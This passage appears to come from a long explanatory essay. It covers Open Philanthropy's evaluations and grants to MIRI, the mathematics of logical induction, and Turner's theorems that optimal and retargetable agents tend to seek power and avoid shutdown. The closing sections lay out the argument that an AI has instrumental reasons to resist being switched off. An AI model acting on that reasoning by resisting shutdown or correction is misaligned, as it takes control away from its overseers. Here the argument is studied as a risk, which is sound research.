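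Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the HOL paper, and reported very mixed reviews of *Optimal Predictors*. It judged the combined output comparable to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand them better.

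### Why MIRI got money anyway

Open Philanthropy would have given MIRI about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as it could. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because of its reservations about the research. Even so, MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

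Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. One reason to give something was that its verdict on MIRI's work might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, so hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its work. If the verdict was wrong, the loss could be large, because conventional funders were unlikely to support MIRI.

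Most of Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had nothing to do with theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values since 2001. It had drawn people into the field, and it was starting a new research programme closer to machine learning. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some compensation for the great deal of time they had spent on the review. The grades therefore affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one.

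Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant the next year. After two years, it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. It increased its support before the two years were up, to $3.75 million over three years.

The review may also have affected other donors. MIRI's autumn fundraiser brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000, although donations in November and December made up the difference. Gregory Lewis, a critic who joined the discussion of the appeal, suspected that the review had discouraged donors. Soares said they might also have come to expect Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's expenses. Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

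### What Soares predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares how likely each group was to find each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The reviewers did not use this scale, so the outcomes below summarise what they wrote.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | Outcome | Forecast for advisers on AI risk (bad / meh / good) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% / 65% / 10% | One warm review, which called the results "an important milestone" | 55% / 30% / 15% | One adviser found it about as promising as other safety research, the other less promising than usual |
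| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer did not find the results particularly interesting; the other was "not extremely impressed" | 45% / 35% / 20% | The one public review placed it between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both reviewers doubted the proofs and the significance | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | The one public review chose between the same two descriptions |
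| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | "Very mixed" | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | No public review |

Soares expected reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to complain that it ignored standard simplifications from the field of online learning, and several did. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The gap in the paper's proof was arguably such a flaw.

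Soares's forecast for the HOL paper looks like his biggest miss, since the paper got the warmest outside review after he had given that a 10% chance. If his four forecasts for outside reviewers are independent, they imply about a 50% chance that at least one paper would get a "good" verdict, so the surprise was that the HOL paper was the one to get it. Soares had expected most readers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding a qualified reviewer, but the one it found knew the literature in detail. A reviewer who knew it less well might have graded the paper very differently.

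Soares also disagreed with assessing each paper separately. He had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. Each gives a simple method for one part of good mathematical guesswork, one respecting logical relations and the other learning from observed patterns. He thought the result was interesting because these methods are hard to combine, which reviewers were unlikely to credit if they graded the papers separately. MIRI reported that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. It concluded that if reviewers had missed their importance, either MIRI had explained it badly or it was hard to see from the papers alone.

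MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, a negative verdict is weak evidence. For example, reviewers might be unimpressed 80% of the time if the agenda is fruitful and 90% of the time if it is not. A funder who initially saw a 20% chance that the agenda was fruitful would then lower that estimate to about 18% after a negative verdict, or raise it to about 33% after a positive one. By MIRI's account, the warm review of the HOL paper should therefore have counted for more than the cool reviews of the others. Open Philanthropy noted the warning but saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods.

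### Is a difficult proof a bad sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected difficulty as a measure of progress. In an email that Soares published with his replies to the reviews, Yudkowsky argued that wherever MIRI's current solution looks hard, its researchers are "flailing around" and using complicated results to understand a confusing subject a little better. He expected the techniques that eventually go into a safe AI to have very simple cores. Such an idea might take three paragraphs to explain, and it would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. His example was Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which the idea of a causal model is simple, although proving everything Pearl had to say about causal models is not.

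Yudkowsky thought progress at this stage meant conceptual clarity. In his example, people first joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous, then realise that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. Later they solve this problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for real machine learning systems. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such indifference did not work at all, but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress because anyone who knew of it would avoid the obvious mistakes.

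His standard would nearly reverse the grades. The HOL paper, which only about 20 people could have started, looks like flailing around, while a result that takes a student two days might contain a simple core. Soares made a related point about *Asymptotic Convergence*, saying that its proof had taken less than a week and that the impressive step was lead author Scott Garrabrant's insight into which problems to formalise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that year, partly agreed. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), he called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", since stating a problem precisely can be the real work and the solution may then be easy. He found it plausible that the output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford, a higher standard than Open Philanthropy's wording suggested.

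This defence is weakened because the reviewers looked at more than the proofs. The complaint about sequences of implications in *Inductive Coherence* was about whether MIRI had chosen the right definition, and choosing definitions is the part of the work that Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt valued most.

On its own, Yudkowsky's standard gives a funder little to test. A hard proof shows that the researchers are still confused, but they chose the topic because it is confusing. An easy proof may contain a simple core or may be trivial, and a failed proposal can count as progress. If MIRI is also right that good work would not impress reviewers, their indifference is weak evidence either way. A funder who accepts all of this could follow an agenda for years without seeing anything that counts against it.

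Over a longer period, however, the standard has testable consequences. If usable ideas have simple cores, an agenda's complicated results should eventually be replaced by simple ones, and central results that were still hard after ten years would be a bad sign. Simple ideas should also spread. Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit to come from future students who would know not to repeat an old mistake, so a funder can check whether people outside the group work on its problems and avoid the mistakes it identified.

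A group can also set itself a deadline. In 2015 Soares set MIRI the "very ambitious" goal of developing a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A naturalised version would be part of the world it reasons about. A funder could have checked in 2020 whether such a theory existed, but missing such an ambitious target would be only mild evidence against the agenda. In 2025 Demski and colleagues could still offer only sketches of how an agent might trust its later self.

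### Dewey's assessment in 2017

A year after the review, Dewey (2017) gave his own assessment in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He thought that if the research reached a high level of maturity and few people pursued other approaches to alignment, there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. Taking other alignment research into account, he put the chance at around 10%, and considered this the figure that mattered for funding.

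Dewey accepted much of MIRI's argument. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system they could not describe well enough to be confident in it. He doubted whether this research would supply such a description. The research aimed at complete, principled accounts of reasoning, and he had found no case of one helping anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest precedent, but he could report only that two accomplished researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. The theories might also be impractical to approximate, or might use concepts that fit neural networks badly.

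He also counted the lack of support among AI researchers as evidence. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as corrigibility, had attracted researchers at an AI safety centre in Berkeley, so MIRI's unusual style could not fully explain the lack of support. He thought the reviews supported this, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and some had praised the HOL paper. He would not have expected that if MIRI's writing style had simply put them off. As a counterexample, he acknowledged that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance.

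He lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% because of a competing approach, which he associated with Christiano, of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought there was about a 75% chance that research of this kind was more promising. But he respected MIRI's researchers and their record of thinking about AI risk, and thought it would be wrong to give their view a probability as low as 1%. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size. It could keep producing evidence about whether its approach applied to real systems, but he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

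Soares replied that the danger lay in design choices that seem minor at first but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Claude Shannon offered better examples of useful theory.

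Dewey asked which specific failures the research would prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had many predictable failures in mind, but that its research problems seldom matched them one to one. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner faces it, and it expected a better understanding of such reasoners to help with many failures at once. This is a reasonable way to choose basic research, but it doesn't give a funder a specific failure to look for.

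Dewey suggested a more direct test. The Go program AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a game it cannot search to the end, which is a form of logical uncertainty. MIRI's theory might help explain how such a program could go wrong. Success in cases like this was most likely to raise his estimate, and repeated failure would count against the agenda before anyone built a superintelligent machine.

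One commenter objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach, and that probably nobody outside MIRI knew its work better.

The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with deep learning, and the advisers had thought MIRI's agenda especially unlikely to help if AI was developed that way. An early contributor to agent foundations, commenting on the AI alignment retrospective *What just happened* (2026), wrote that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AIs that companies are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another participant countered that only a few people had come close to seriously attempting a theory of intelligence as simple and powerful as those in physics,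 far fewer than had worked on improving deep learning.

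## Logical induction and the larger grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million a year. The main new evidence was one expert's enthusiasm for one result, logical induction, which MIRI had not finished writing up at the time of the 2016 review.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction is a method for handling logical uncertainty, such as a reasoner's 10% confidence that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory rules out that figure because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

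The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a solution. One is that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has settled either claim. Another is that statements rated 80% likely should turn out true about 80% of the time.

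No method can have all 17 properties. One is that confidence in a true general statement should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases, which a computable method cannot achieve if its beliefs also become logically consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up this property and four others that were either unachievable or unclear. They designed their method only to be computable and hard to exploit by betting, and proved that ten more of the properties follow.

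### The criterion

The method treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%.

A slow "deductive process" supplies theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs that read the price history and place orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

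A trader's holdings have a value under each "plausible" way of labelling statements true or false, meaning each way that fits the theorems listed so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

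Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one set of shares is worth $10 on every plausible labelling, so the trader is at least $5 ahead without knowing which statement is true.

The criterion relaxes the requirement in an older argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker can also do this to anyone who is ignorant of even one logical fact, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only from bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently.

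### Why such a market exists

The main theorem is that for any deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. The proof constructs one.

1. List all efficient traders. This is possible because each one is a program with a time limit. On day n, use only the first n.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget on any plausible labelling.
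3. Combine the copies into one large "trading firm", in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies' losses can never add up to more than $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the firm.
4. Each day, set prices at which the firm's orders for that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the statements turn out. Over all days the firm gains less than $1, so it does not exploit the market. By step 3, no efficient trader does.

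Step 4 is the hard one because the firm's orders depend on the prices the market maker is trying to set. For example, a sentence could mean "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would always be right, and no price would stop it from trading. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then place no order at some price in between.

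For many statements, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions. It considers an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. The theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one close enough.

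### What follows from the criterion

Most of the paper's other theorems have the same kind of proof, which shows that some trader could exploit a market without the desired property.

A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the statement for that input, but this may take far longer than n days. In a logical inductor, the price of the statement about input n on day n still approaches $1. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents, never risking more than $1.

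Far digits of π work similarly. Suppose a sequence of digits is so distant that nobody can calculate them in time, and no efficient method based on the market's prices can pick out the 7s. If the price of "this digit is a 7" kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and gain an average of 2 cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay $1. The price therefore approaches 10 cents and stays near there until someone calculates the digit.

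The result on self-trust bears on the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". If a logical inductor now rates a statement as unlikely, but supposes that it will later rate it above 95%, then on that supposition its current probability is also at least about 95%. By Löb's theorem, a reliable formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Logical inductors get a probabilistic version of this trust without contradiction.

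Logical inductors avoid the paradoxes because the theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one. For a sentence that means "my price on day n will be below 80 cents", the price on day n converges to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also comes to expect that no contradiction will turn up within any computable length of proof. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since the axioms neither prove nor disprove this.

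This meets part of what MIRI wanted from a solution to the Löbian obstacle. The theorem concerns one algorithm's trust in its own later probabilities, but MIRI's self-modifying operating system would also have to trust the actions of a successor, which might use a different algorithm.

### What the theorem leaves out

MIRI announced the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", which understates its inefficiency. To test one list of prices, the algorithm checks the firm's profit under every combination of truth values. If the firm trades in 100 statements, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test an enormous number of price lists each day. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are not for practical use.

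The other main problem is that the guarantees hold only in the limit, which a faster algorithm wouldn't change. "Logical Induction" also proves that no computable rule can determine how long to wait. Suppose a rule gave, for any theorem, a day after which its price must stay above 99 cents, and did the same for every other level below $1. To find out whether a statement is a theorem, you could search for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles somewhere below $1 and eventually breaks the rule. This procedure would decide, for any statement, whether it is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

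A logical inductor could therefore have absurd prices for its first billion days. The criterion permits this as long as the later prices are good enough, so it guarantees nothing about how a particular machine will behave on a particular day.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar objection to *Inductive Coherence*, MIRI's earlier paper on the subject. In a review that Soares quotes, the adviser wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably". The adviser's example of good research was work on Q-learning, a popular way to train systems by reward. Researchers found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, designed a corrected version called double Q-learning, and improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that this kind of work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

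Logical induction also has no way to focus its computation on particular questions, so someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make the algorithm concentrate on related statements. And it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. Soares and others at MIRI thought that agents need such answers to make decisions. A deterministic program choosing among three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, although it will take only one.

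Garrabrant and colleagues defended the result by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones that have predicted well. No computer can run it, but machine learning methods often work similarly, consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones. They hoped that logical induction would lead to practical methods in the same way. Useful methods do resemble Solomonoff's theory, but the comparison doesn't show that their inventors needed it. Dewey had raised the same doubt about AIXI, which builds on Solomonoff's work.

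### Was it surprising?

Soares traced the surprise to the two papers that reviewers had graded as weak. *Inductive Coherence* gave a simple method for respecting logical relations, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave one for following observed frequencies. The two methods had seemed incompatible, so each paper had solved only the easier half of the problem.

The market does both by requiring less of each expert. The usual methods for pooling expert advice need every expert to make predictions, but a trader only has to detect one kind of mistake. One trader might use only the frequency of 7s in π, and buy shares in the claim that a digit is 7 when the price is too low. Another might use no facts about π, but sell one share of each of ten mutually exclusive claims when their prices add up to $1.20, since it will have to pay out at most $1. The market has to set prices that neither trader can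 keep profiting from.

Before the reviews, Soares gave a 70% chance that Christiano would consider the two papers together to be legitimate progress on logical uncertainty. He also guessed that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar calibre, would be at least a little excited to see both. These forecasts were about how people would react to the earlier papers. Nobody seems to have written down odds on whether a single computable method could have all the properties of logical inductors.

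Earlier failures are better evidence that the result was surprising. Researchers had proposed requirements for this kind of reasoning for more than half a century, and in 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that several attractive ones conflict. An informed person in 2015 therefore had reason to doubt that a computable method could meet twelve of them at once, and even more reason to doubt that ten would follow from the other two.

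### The grant

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support, earlier than it had planned to reconsider its funding. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains that the annual $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's money, to keep the organisation from depending on it, so MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

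Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Both the field in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone else with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

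Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, given the balance of its technical advisers' opinions. But it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory based on one review, but it also considered MIRI's long record of thinking about AI risk, its distinctive perspective, and how closely its values matched Open Philanthropy's own. Open Philanthropy had by then made several other large grants in the field, so this one seemed less likely to look like a special endorsement.

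If a small chance of a very large benefit justifies a grant, one well-informed enthusiast can matter more than several sceptics. Suppose a funder initially thinks the research has a 10% chance of being fruitful, close to Dewey's estimate. An outstanding researcher might be this enthusiastic 30% of the time if the research is fruitful and 10% of the time if it is not. If the funder chose one such researcher at random and found them this enthusiastic, the estimate would rise to 25%.

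But the strength of this evidence depends on how the funder found the enthusiast. If it asked ten experts and would have acted on a single positive answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 97% if the research is fruitful and 65% if it is not, assuming they judge independently. The estimate then rises only to about 14%. Open Philanthropy said it had previously looked for such an enthusiast without success, but did not say how many people it had asked. A fuller account of the reviewer's reasons would have made the number of people asked less important, because other experts could have judged those reasons.

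### Objections and a lost bet

The lack of published reasons was one of the main complaints on a forum for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. One critic pointed out that Open Philanthropy had explained the $500,000 grant at length but wrote only a few paragraphs about a grant more than seven times as large. When the critic asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name.

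The critic also thought that a panel should have judged the work instead of one person, and that an open competition would have let other research groups apply. Researchers compete before expert panels for the European Research Council's starting grants, which are typically about €1.5 million, less than half the size of this grant. A panel would have protected Open Philanthropy against one person's enthusiasm. But Open Philanthropy had already consulted a group of reviewers in 2016, and panels that decide by majority tend to reject projects that most experts doubt and a few think might be extremely valuable. Publishing the reviewer's arguments anonymously would have answered more of the complaint, if the reviewer had agreed.

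Critics also complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published *Logical Induction* in the two years since it appeared online. This was only partly fair, because computer scientists commonly publish at conferences, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) had presented the criterion and its main consequences in the proceedings of a July 2017 conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. But that paper is 15 pages long, while the full version with its proofs is more than 120, and referees of a short paper don't usually check that much additional mathematics. None of these critics claimed to have found an error in the proof.

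The grant also settled a $1,000 bet between Gregory Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman. Lewis had bet that a second review would not be more favourable, and he lost. He had written in 2016 that if logical induction took off as MIRI hoped, it would probably resolve his doubts about the institute's lack of tangible achievements. After losing, he conceded that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. The bet was a good test of how a funder's opinion would change, but it depended on the same single review as the grant, so it adds no independent evidence about the theorem.

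In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, including money it added that November. It saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before and did not cite a new theorem. A committee that advised on grants to effective altruist organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

### The later record

Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested several uses for their result. Economists and game theorists could use logical inductors in place of models in which people know every logical consequence of their beliefs. AI researchers could build a simplified market for a limited field, using simple, fast traders and standard methods for approximating the prices, and see whether it learned to follow logical patterns. Such an experiment would have tested the theorem's relevance much more directly than another expert review.

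The best-known later work has been theoretical. One theorist asked the converse question of whether every logical inductor is equivalent to some market of traders, which would mean that the market is not just one convenient way to construct an inductor. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions, with a theory of agents that choose by testing the predictions of competing hypotheses. Demski and colleagues were still hoping in 2025 to use logical induction to explain how an agent could trust its later choices. This work has had real consequences within agent foundations, but it has not done what Dewey had asked for, which was to help someone predict or fix a fault in an actual AI system.

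The 2017 grant was for general support, and over the following years MIRI put much of its effort into a different research programme, which involved more engineering and which it mostly kept private. At the end of 2020 Soares judged that this programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted ways with its agent foundations team the same year.

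## The power-seeking theorems and their author's second thoughts

The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro argued for it informally in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. If they are right, even a machine built to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while off. Much of the case for catastrophic risk from AI depends on this thesis, so alignment researchers had good reason to want a proof.

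The best-known attempt came from Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, who came to the subject through an experiment whose result he could not explain. To stop agents from doing accidental damage, he had designed a penalty for changing their own ability to pursue other goals, which he generated at random. In one test, an agent could take a short cut by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or go a slightly longer way round. The penalty favoured the longer way, although nothing in it referred to boxes. Turner wrote his paper on power to find a formal account of why protecting random abilities should also protect the ones people care about. He told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, in 2021 that he'd had no such account at the time of the experiment.

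### Power and "most"

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, after revising it heavily. For a state s in a Markov decision process, with discount factor γ and a range of possible reward functions R, the definition is

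POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in will choose the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

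These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that would hold whatever someone believed about the agent's goals, and they got it by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but assigns them to different states. In their sense, an action is optimal "for most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the action as favour its rival.

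The smallest interesting case has three final outcomes: shutdown, A and B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3, one to each outcome.

| Shutdown | A | B | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is optimal in two of the six permutations, and staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 other outcomes instead of two, shutdown would be optimal in only 1% of permutations.

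The general proof works by swapping rewards. Imagine a robot that must choose between two doors. The left door leads to two places where it can stay forever, and the right door leads to three. Pair each place on the left with a different place on the right. If a reward function makes the left door the better choice, the best reward is on the left. Swapping the rewards within each pair moves that reward to the right, so the right door becomes the better choice. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so for every permutation that favours the left door there is at least one that favours the right. Turner and colleagues say in such cases that the right door's outcomes "contain a copy" of the left door's. Their main theorem, slightly simplified, is:

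If one option's long-run outcomes include a copy of another's, and neither option shares outcomes with the remaining alternatives, the first option is optimal for most reward functions.

The theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so it describes where such an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot can pass through the middle of a room without staying there, but it can never leave a shutdown state, so it must avoid shutdown if its best outcome lies elsewhere. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into the nearest ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who turns the other way can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most ways of rewarding those outcomes, including ways unrelated to the usual score, an optimal player avoids the ghost.

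Turner and colleagues also proved that states with more options tend to have more power. They cautioned that real agents often see only part of their surroundings and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that makes choices according to an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from shutdown to survival if every setting that leads to shutdown can be permuted into one that leads to survival.

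Many procedures have this property. One imaginary agent has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and shuts down only when the dial is at 1, so it survives at five of the six settings. Another picks one of the three outcomes at random and survives with probability 2/3 at every setting. An agent that picks the outcome with the lowest reward also qualifies, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only two rows of the table above. An agent that always shuts down does not have the property.

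The sequel also shows how lopsided the count can get, a question the first paper left open. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be permuted in n ways into settings that lead to survival, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown. In the table, n is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to machine learning by treating training as the procedure and the reward function as its setting. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot make it go elsewhere, and it is not retargetable in this way. An algorithm that explores better might learn to stay and take the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords. If the two rewards were swapped, it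 would leave to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many tasks.

The count depends on what the permutation rearranges. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards attach to its first action, "down" is one action among five, so most permutations make one of the other four the best choice, and the player dies. If the rewards attach to what the player sees 1,000 steps later, most permutations make surviving the best choice, so it climbs down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over actions less worrying but less useful in practice.

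For real systems, the crucial assumption is that permuting the rewards in training would also permute what the trained agent pursues. The paper labels its argument for this as speculation, and compares it to changing a person's priorities by changing their reward circuitry. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as" learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

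Training complicates the count because it tends to eliminate goals that would have scored badly. But it may not determine how an agent values outcomes that never came up in training, and a count could still apply to those. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that power-seeking "can be probable and predictive" for trained agents. Two philosophers have since described limits of their result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts it among the theorems that assume an agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups it with results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which he distinguishes from results about gaining power.

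### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Before the sequel appeared, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. He gave the example of a policy optimal for human reproduction. People who followed it would probably be born already knowing an enormous amount, so it doesn't help predict what actual people do. In a world as complicated as ours, an optimal policy would need unlimited computation. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet with the right answer to every question, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

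Turner answered that researchers often start with a simplified model, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere. He thought it better to start there and then ask which differences from real cows matter than to forbid such models. Ngo replied that some simplified models no longer describe the original subject. He gave the example of a modeller who can make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite mass, and who then treats the resulting black hole as a prediction that cows roll downhill.

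Turner described two arguments to show which inferences he thought were safe. The bad one starts with a hypothetical world where the laws of physics grant godlike powers to anyone who performs some convoluted series of actions. Those actions would be optimal for almost any goal, but no real agent would discover them. The better argument is that even people can see that most goals go better if the agent isn't switched off, so a more intelligent agent would see it too. Similarly, someone who can't guess Garry Kasparov's opening move can still be sure that he won't allow checkmate in two moves.

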